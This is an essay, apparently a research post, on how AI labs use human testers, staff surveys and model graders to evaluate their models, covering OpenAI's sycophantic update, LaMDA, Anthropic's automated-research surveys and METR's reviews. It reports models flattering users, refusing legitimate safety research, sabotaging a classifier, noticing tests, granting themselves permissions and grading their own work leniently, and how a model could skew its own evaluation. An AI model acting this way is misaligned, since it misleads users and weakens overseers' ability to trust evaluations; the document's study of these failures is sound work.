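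The testers knew how earlier versions of ChatGPT behaved, and they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. This probably helped them notice a change that nobody had designed a test to measure. Someone who had never used ChatGPT might have assumed that it always praised people this much.

But many people in the A/B test had presumably used ChatGPT before, and they liked HH. Besides having experience, the testers were there to apply a standard, and they talked to the model to judge it rather than to get other work done. The Model Behavior team had another possible source of bias, because it had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and was now judging a version that may have gone too far. Auditors would call this a self-review threat, but the team still objected to the version.

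A tester's sense of normal can also shift. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether the team had objected to GG. A tester who compares each version only with the one before could miss a gradual change, so keeping an older version for comparison would help.

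### A warning that could not stop the launch

The update had good results, but OpenAI's expert testers had raised what the company called "subjective flags." OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial had responded well. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company, and the testers had no comparable figure to support their concerns. Those concerns also could not block a launch. OpenAI used even its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

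The auditors' definition of quality multiplies the chance of finding a fault by the chance of reporting it. Some of OpenAI's testers did both, at least in general terms, and the faulty update still went out. For an evaluation meant to prevent harm, the formula needs another term:

protection = chance of finding a fault × chance of reporting it × chance that someone acts on the report

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about the model's flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

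Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That is easier to say in hindsight. We know about the testers' warning because it proved right, and OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 9 of those and 27 of the 90 good ones. Only a quarter of their 36 warnings would be correct. If OpenAI acted on every warning, it would delay three good updates for each bad one it stopped. This would be worthwhile if releasing a bad update did more than three times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is plausible with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, especially if each delay lasted only a few days. The update and warning figures are invented, but a company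 could estimate the real ones by recording its testers' impressions before each launch and later comparing them with how the update turned out.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give vibe checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

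The tests for sycophancy appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for models' answers in conversations resembling real use, with lower scores being better. The main fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 per cent less often with free users and 75 per cent less often with paying ones.

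OpenAI had therefore turned the testers' concern into a number, which would make it harder to overlook next time. But it also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic. The result would be more convincing if testers who did not know the scores also found GPT-5 less flattering. A sycophancy score will also not detect unexpected changes in other behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added further tests, including one for emotional reliance, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

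OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The testers in April 2025 could not block a model, though such an evaluation could depend entirely on automated scores.

Anthropic publishes staff impressions more openly but limits their role. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it calls them "illustrative" and says they should not count for or against the formal evaluations, because they depend on who was using the model and for what. Some staff noticed, for instance, that the model could seem disrespectful when giving tasks to other agents, and Anthropic said it would like to monitor this.

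Impressions have also led Anthropic to change its tests. Its staff noticed that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was sometimes slow to refer people in crisis to help and occasionally validated their reluctance to seek it. Anthropic then replaced the automated grader it used for long conversations about suicide and self-harm with two more specialised ones. This change does not show that an impression alone would delay a release.

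### A tester who believed the chatbot was a person

Blake Lemoine's case shows how familiarity can mislead a tester. Lemoine, a Google software engineer, volunteered in 2021 to test whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, used discriminatory or hateful language. When he asked it about religion, he noticed it talking about its rights and personhood, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). He kept talking to it for his "own personal edification", he told NPR (*The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022), and one day it told him it had a soul. CNN (2022) reported that he had exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA before claiming it was conscious.

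Lemoine gave several reasons for believing LaMDA was a person. It described feelings and a fear of being turned off, and it changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022) quotes him as saying it had also been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted and what rights it had. But he told Tiku that he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

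Lemoine set out his evidence in a memo to Google's executives. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) presented an interview that he and a colleague had edited together from nine conversations. He disclosed the editing, did not reword LaMDA's answers, and linked to the full transcripts. He also asked LaMDA whether he might just be projecting human qualities onto it.

Other questions were leading. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. He later said the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person, and promised to do everything he could to make others treat it well. Auditors would call this an advocacy threat, because he was promoting the interests of the system he was judging. He had also noticed that LaMDA claimed experiences it could not have had, such as being in a classroom. When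 he asked about this, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise, and he went on using its descriptions of its feelings as evidence.

Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and "lots of evidence against it". It also pointed out that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had made such a claim. According to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and fired him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded", but said it fired him for breaking its employment and data security policies.

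Being in a minority did not make Lemoine wrong, since OpenAI's uneasy testers were also outnumbered by satisfied users. Tiku's conversation with LaMDA gave a better reason to doubt him. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said that she had not treated it like a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. She tried again, following his advice on how to talk to it, and the conversation flowed.

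His explanation also undermines his evidence. If LaMDA adapted its answers to what people seemed to want, it would consistently claim to be a person to someone who treated it as one for six months, whether or not it was sentient. And if he took every "yes" as sincere and every "no" as an attempt to please, no answer could have changed his mind.

### Telling a useful impression from attachment

Affection for a model is a warning sign, but it is hard to measure and doesn't prove bad judgement. After Google put him on leave, Lemoine wrote on his blog that he missed LaMDA. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers who tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Those testers may still have tested it well.

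It is more useful to ask what other people would observe if the tester were right. If HH flattered people more than GG, others could compare the two. OpenAI could have given ten people who had not heard the complaint unlabelled access to both versions and asked which was more flattering. If they were only guessing, the chance that at least nine would pick HH is:

(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11/1,024 ≈ 1 per cent

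Such a test might have taken an afternoon and would have given the testers a number to put beside the A/B results. It would not have shown how much harm the flattery could do, so somebody would still have had to judge that.

No comparable test could have settled Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, because there is no accepted way to tell whether a chatbot is. Futurism noted in a later interview that he still believed some AI systems were sentient. But colleagues could have tested his claim that LaMDA was consistent by having people with different expectations ask it the same questions. Tiku's first conversation suggests that the answers would have varied.

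A company can therefore partly check a tester's impression before the outcome is known, if the tester can turn it into a claim that others can test. Some good warnings will be too vague for that at first, as "slightly off" might have been. A vague impression could still be enough reason to delay a launch for a few days while other testers look for its cause.

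## Laboratory staff as judges: Anthropic's surveys on automating research

OpenAI's testers had little influence over the April 2025 update because their impressions had no formal standing. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff opinion has sometimes been the main evidence on whether a Claude model could take over the work of the company's researchers. A model that could improve its successors with little human help might make AI advance faster than people could make it safe. If staff say a model is close to having this ability, Anthropic has to examine its risks more thoroughly, which could delay a release.

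### What the safety policy asks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of ability that call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. For AI research, the company has asked whether a model can replace its researchers and whether AI has greatly accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the acceleration threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic will consider it met when both of these are true:

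- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company could cross this threshold long before a model could replace anybody. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. METR made this point when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which focused on full automation.

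### When the tests ran out of room

Anthropic used to rely more on automated tests. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists tasks such as forecasting time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. A model that fails such tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher, but one that passes them may still be unable to do the whole job. Once scores approach the maximum, the tests also barely distinguish a good model from a much better one.

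According to the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to this point by Opus 4.5. The card also reported heavy users' estimates of how much the model had increased their productivity. The median estimate was a doubling, and the mean was more than a tripling. A few very high answers could explain the difference.

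Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, but he thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of research. Surveying heavy users probably raised the figures, because people tend to use a tool most when it suits their work. In a separate 2025 survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, with a productivity gain of only 50 per cent.

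### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether the model could be a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

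Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five who did not, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or "had more pessimistic views upon reflection". It wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR's original review, summarised by METR (2026), objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

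METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. If all 16 employees had put the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", just as they would have at 1 per cent. Most people would find the first estimate alarming and the second reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

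METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured these five heavily, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even a neutral follow-up can bias a survey if it covers only one side. Suppose that ten of 20 employees believe a model meets the threshold and ten do not, and that two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The first count is still ten to ten, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then questions only those who said "yes", the two who did so by mistake will switch to "no", but the two who wrongly said "no" will not be asked, so the count becomes eight to twelve.

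The survey's wording may have pushed answers the same way. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's scale of AI risk, and its opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs" for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubted that respondents could judge what the model might do with better tools if they had not spent much time with it. An employee who has used Claude for thousands of hours may have used a new version for only a few days. METR therefore asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

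METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this judgment largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a relevant science. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared.

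### Four times as productive at what?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that the model had quadrupled their output, The Decoder reported. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and pointed to recent research by METR. In the model's system card, Anthropic also gave a fourfold figure and said it was consistent with the company's own experience.

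Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that AI helped the company as much as making every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times the normal speed. The second would be a much larger gain, because people use AI for some tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Redwood guessed that the second measure was only about 1.55.

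METR found a similar difference when it surveyed technical workers. Their median estimate of their speed-up was threefold, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question.

Even an accurate answer about productivity would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which concerns the pace of progress. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and part of the progress comes from training models with more computing power. Redwood uses a simple model to allow for both. If researchers work s times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then:

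pace of overall progress = 2/3 × s^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent reflects the wait for experiments, and the final third is the contribution of larger training runs. The result is about 1.76 for the employees' figure of s = 4, and about 1.18 for Redwood's guess of 1.55. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. For s = 4, these give a pace of 1.3 and 2.1 respectively, so the same survey answer could put Anthropic well below its threshold or slightly above it.

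Other estimates of how much faster researchers must work for progress to double vary even more:

| Estimate by | Speed-up of researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Mythos Preview card | About 40 times (ten times the reported gain) |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times |
| Cotra | About 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times to sustain it |

Cotra's figure rises over time because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. Redwood was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure and asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

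### Which way staff might be biased

The people who answer these surveys use Claude heavily and work for Anthropic, which sells it, and many own shares in the company. Each of these ties could bias their answers in either direction.

| Tie | Could make the model seem more capable | Could make it seem less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Work can feel faster than it is, as in METR's developer trial | She remembers the mistakes she had to repair |
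| Employment | She is proud of what her colleagues have built | A high rating could delay their release |
| Shares | Rapid progress makes the company look more valuable | A delay could cost it sales |

Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the question. An employee who says that Claude has quadrupled her output makes the product look good without delaying its launch. If she says that it could replace a junior researcher, she may delay a launch and perhaps be asked to clarify her answer. So we might expect biased staff to report large productivity gains but deny that the model meets the threshold.

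Anthropic's surveys found this pattern, but unbiased staff could have produced it too, because a model can save an expert a lot of time and still be unable to work for a week without her. Some employees may also be biased in the opposite direction, because they joined Anthropic out of concern about AI and take signs of danger more seriously than most people would.

Anthropic could measure some of these effects. It could ask staff the same question about a rival's model of similar ability, since a high rating for that model would not delay anything at Anthropic. It could also tell a random half of the respondents that their answers will affect a release, and compare their answers with those of the other half, who are told nothing. With 16 people, the second test would be almost useless. If 30 per cent of one group of eight and 50 per cent of the other would tend to say "yes", chance could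 easily hide the difference. With 65 in each group, the company would have a reasonable prospect of detecting it.

The people who act on the answers have similar ties. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Rohan Sharma, 2026), the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

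### From opinions to trends

Anthropic has also published figures that do not depend on anyone's impressions. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily more useful work.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless used a similar figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

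By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also tracking its models' scores on AECI, its version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single number. If AI is accelerating research, the scores should rise more steeply than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has sections on this trend, internal measures of acceleration, and research tasks. It concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and did not cross the acceleration threshold.

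Anthropic was less certain in private than in the public version of its August risk report, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

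A gap of 0.03 is far too small to measure, so Anthropic had to judge which side of the threshold to report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has also published estimates in its system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a model from Anthropic's separate Haiku line.

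### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also had employee surveys but not unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

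METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen before and after October 2025, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
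| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so the index shares some of the problems of the tests that the surveys replaced.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. At 1.9 times the old pace, the gain is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the top. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She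 reports that Anthropic said in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The main estimate came from benchmark scores, so it did not depend on how productive employees felt. But the scores cannot show why progress sped up, and METR may have relied more on staff accounts to explain that. Readers can't tell how much it relied on them, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

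Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed a conflict of interest involving one team member. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, much as METR had to trust some of what Anthropic's staff told it.

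The assessment lends some support to the staff's reports of large gains. According to Cotra, employees using internal models were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times by late 2026. She had calculated that researchers would need to work roughly ten times as fast to sustain the measured pace, but she describes her figure as very uncertain, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, if AI has caused most of the acceleration and the reports are roughly right, the speed-up needed to double progress is probably much lower than the 40 times or so that Anthropic had assumed.

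### Witnesses who no longer write the code

Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code, including scripts and experiments. The Decoder quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. According to the law professor Gadinis (2026), in the article *Berkeley Law professor*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale that it may lose visibility over its own processes because Claude writes most of its code.

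Staff surveys depend on respondents being able to observe the work they describe. An engineer who writes a program herself knows which parts were difficult and which shortcuts she took. If Claude writes it, she may know only what she asked for and whether the result seemed to work. She can still report that she received five times as many programs as last year, but she is less able to judge whether they were good or whether Claude solved the hard parts by copying old solutions.

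She may also lose her sense of how long the work would take without AI. An employee who last programmed by hand in 2025 has to rely on memory, and someone who joined in 2026 may never have done the job unaided. The question about replacing an entry-level researcher has the same weakness, because it assumes that respondents remember what such a researcher could do without AI.

This loss of visibility could bias the answers in either direction. An employee who doesn't see Claude's mistakes will overrate it, while one who doesn't see how much it did on its own may give herself too much credit. Paying staff to be careful or promising them anonymity would not help, because they would be missing the information rather than withholding it.

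Employees can still report reliably on what they do themselves. An engineer can count how often she corrected Claude's choice of experiment last week, or measure how long it worked before she stepped in. If those corrections became rarer on work of similar difficulty, that would be better evidence of growing autonomy than her opinion of whether Claude could replace a colleague. Anthropic would still need to review a sample of the work she had accepted, since she might be making fewer corrections because she had stopped checking Claude's choices.

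## When the model helps run its own evaluation

Anthropic uses Claude to work on its code, including the software that tests Claude. It acknowledged this in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document it published about the model's abilities and safety. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the software for evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems.

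### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic saw a risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software used to measure it. It also warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". But it did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and had found no evidence of such goals in this one.

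That lack of evidence is less reassuring because Opus 4.6 may have helped repair the evaluations behind it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, so the case did not rest entirely on Anthropic's own software.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure the same month but presented it as a selling point. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team behind this coding model used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and "diagnose test results and evaluations". Some headlines said Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement and said some other software companies already used AI for similar tasks.

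OpenAI also described a case in which the model more or less reviewed itself. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was doing per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and users' positive and negative replies. It ran them over all the session logs and reported that people were happier with the new version. This may well be true, but a rule that counts "great" as a positive reply would also count sarcastic uses of the word.

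Models play a larger part in the evaluations described in Anthropic's later cards. In its automated behavioural audit, one model probes the model under test and another scores the transcripts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.5 as the grader. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic had previously relied on the preceding model to avoid self-grading, but this time used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section for Claude's own review of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

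Model graders also produce figures that outsiders use to judge safety. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a grader scored 43 per cent of transcripts at 6 or more out of 10 for "evaluation awareness". A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and changed something substantive as a result.

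In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz complains that most of the model's card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for disclosing so much but called for independent evaluators "with real authority".

### Where an error could enter

A model can help at every stage of an evaluation, and a mistake has a different effect at each.

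| Step | Possible error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | The model leaves out a kind of failure to which it is prone | The failure never comes up |
| Fixing the test code | It makes a crashed run count as a pass | The score rises although the model has not improved |
| Grading the answers | It accepts a confident wrong answer | A failure counts as a success |
| Summarising transcripts | It describes a bypassed permission check as a "workaround" | The evaluator sees no reason to open the transcript |
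| Drafting the report | It writes "no evidence of deception" when few tests looked for deception | Readers are more reassured than they should be |

Evaluators can correct grading errors by regrading saved transcripts, and they can rewrite a misleading summary. An overlooked test is harder to correct for, because there is no transcript to check.

Errors in test code are also dangerous when they lower a score. If a bug stops a model from using its tools in a hacking test, the model will look less able to hack than it is, and its developer may release it with weak safeguards. The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. In one of Anthropic's research tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard one.

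Sometimes a model refuses to help with a test. Anthropic gave its models a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14 per cent of them, compared with around 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, a user asked for software that would disguise test prompts as ordinary use so that the tested model would not recognise them. Opus 4.6 declined, partly on the grounds that the software would undermine safety evaluations, although it was meant to improve them.

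A model that agreed to help and then did the job badly on purpose would be worse than one that refused, because a refusal is visible. Anthropic tested for this by asking models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain content, in a scenario designed to make them dislike its purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 sabotaged the classifier 0.8 per cent of the time, in one case by setting the threshold so high that it would produce no meaningful results. Opus 4.6 never did so, but Anthropic admitted that the scenario was contrived and that a model might behave differently if it suspected a test.

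### Why this is a self-review threat

A model that grades its own answers, or that repairs a test and then analyses the results, poses a self-review threat, like an accountant who audits her own figures. It may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the original mistake, which will then look correct.

A human evaluator may go easy on a model she uses because she has grown used to its faults or would hate to lose it. A model that helps run its own evaluation may instead be biased because training has led it to prefer answers that resemble the ones it would write.

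The bias would also be harder to average out. Ten human graders have different habits and may partly correct one another, whereas ten copies of a model share the same training. A model that tends to overlook a certain kind of deception will keep overlooking it across 10,000 transcripts. A person who accepts the model's verdicts out of automation bias won't catch these errors.

Researchers studying a model's bias can show it the same answer twice, with a different author's name each time, and it will not remember the first showing. This is an advantage over studying human graders, who would probably remember it.

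### Separating favouritism from poor grading

The simplest way to look for self-preference is to show a model pairs of answers, one of them its own, and count how often it picks its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can mistake good judgement for self-preference. A model that writes the better answer 90 per cent of the time ought to choose its own answer 90 per cent of the time.

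Later studies therefore used questions with answers that researchers could check, such as maths problems, or asked other models to decide which answer was better. This let them separate deserved votes from undeserved ones:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is better, u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is how often it picks its own when that answer is better. Suppose that a is 0.8, u is 0.35 and r is 0.9. Then:

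bias = 0.2 × 0.35 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.01

The grader picks its own answer as the winner in more than a third of the cases where that answer is worse, even though it seems almost perfectly fair overall, and even slightly biased against its own answers. Those cases matter most in a safety evaluation, so researchers have concentrated on u, which they call harmful or illegitimate self-preference.

But even u can mislead, because a model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard and may also be bad at telling others' right answers from wrong ones. It might pick its own wrong answer simply because it is guessing.

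Roytburg and colleagues added a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer the same but replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, so the grader had no answer of its own to favour. In an invented example, a model grades answers to 100 questions that it had answered wrongly, and picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 35 times. When another model's wrong answers replace its own, it picks the wrong answer 30 times.

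self-preference = 35% − 30% = 5 percentage points

The older method would have attributed all 35 votes to self-preference. The control suggests that about 30 came from poor grading and only five from the grader's preference for its own work.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine sets of questions and 37,448 comparisons. On average, poor grading accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the older method measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Individual results varied widely.

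| Grader and task | Preference for its own worse answer | What remained after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN news stories | 49 per cent | −18 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 34 per cent | −8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54 per cent | 20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65 per cent | 23 points |

A negative figure means the grader was harder on its own worse answers than on other models'. The large positive figures come from few cases, because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5 72B had only 20 wrong maths answers to grade. In the invented example, a gap of five votes in 100 could easily be chance. If the votes were independent, a five-point gap would need about 700 questions to be twice its standard error.

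Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), similarly found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Asking the grader to reason step by step before voting did not reliably help either. Roytburg and colleagues tested models much weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current graders.

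The control is also imperfect, because another model's wrong answer may be more or less convincing than the grader's own. The researchers got consistent but less precise results when they compared only answers that were wrong in the same way, and when they used only models of similar overall ability. For open-ended tasks such as translation, they used other language models to judge which answer was better, and those models may be biased too.

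The correction does not make the grader more accurate. In the invented example, the grader still gets 35 of the 100 questions wrong, while an equally skilled grader with no self-preference would get about 30 wrong. Poor grading is therefore a bigger problem than favouritism for a developer that wants to know how often its model fails. Favouritism matters more when a grader ranks several models, because poor grading gives similar help to every model with wrong answers, but only the grader's own model gets the extra five votes.

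### Leniency towards its own actions

In a safety audit, a model usually scores one transcript rather than choosing between two answers. Anthropic also tested its graders for favouritism in this setting, by having them score an AI agent's behaviour for safety from 0 to 10. In some transcripts the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic told the grader either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had.

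Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores when they believed the agent was Claude, especially if their instructions reminded them that they were Claude too. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. *Section 4b*, from the same unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives a similarly small figure for that model.

An average change of 0.2 points could hide a serious incident. Every transcript might receive an extra 0.2 points, which would hardly affect anything. But the average would be the same if 49 transcripts in 50 kept their scores and one rose from 0 to 10. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many scores moved by more than, say, three points.

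Anthropic's test also changed only the name of the supposed author. All the transcripts came from a model other than the graders, so the test could not show whether a grader would recognise and favour Claude's work without being told whose it was. Stated authorship may not be the main cause of leniency. Models tend to judge an action much more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when they are only told that they wrote it. In computer-use tasks, this has changed some ratings substantially.

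Developers can partly avoid this by giving the transcript to a grader in a new conversation, as a document to review. It would be riskier to ask the agent, in the same session as the task, whether it had behaved safely.

A grader may also favour the output of a related model, such as one trained on text the grader wrote. Tech Times warns of this problem, called preference leakage. The grader may be rewarding its own style even though it is judging a different model. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on data generated by other models. If these included earlier versions of Claude, an earlier version used as the grader would still be related to Mythos 5.1.

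This limits what we can learn from the Mythos Preview audit. The scores showed the same trends whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview did the grading, which is evidence that Mythos Preview did not favour itself. But if both graders were equally lenient towards Claude models, their scores would agree just as well.

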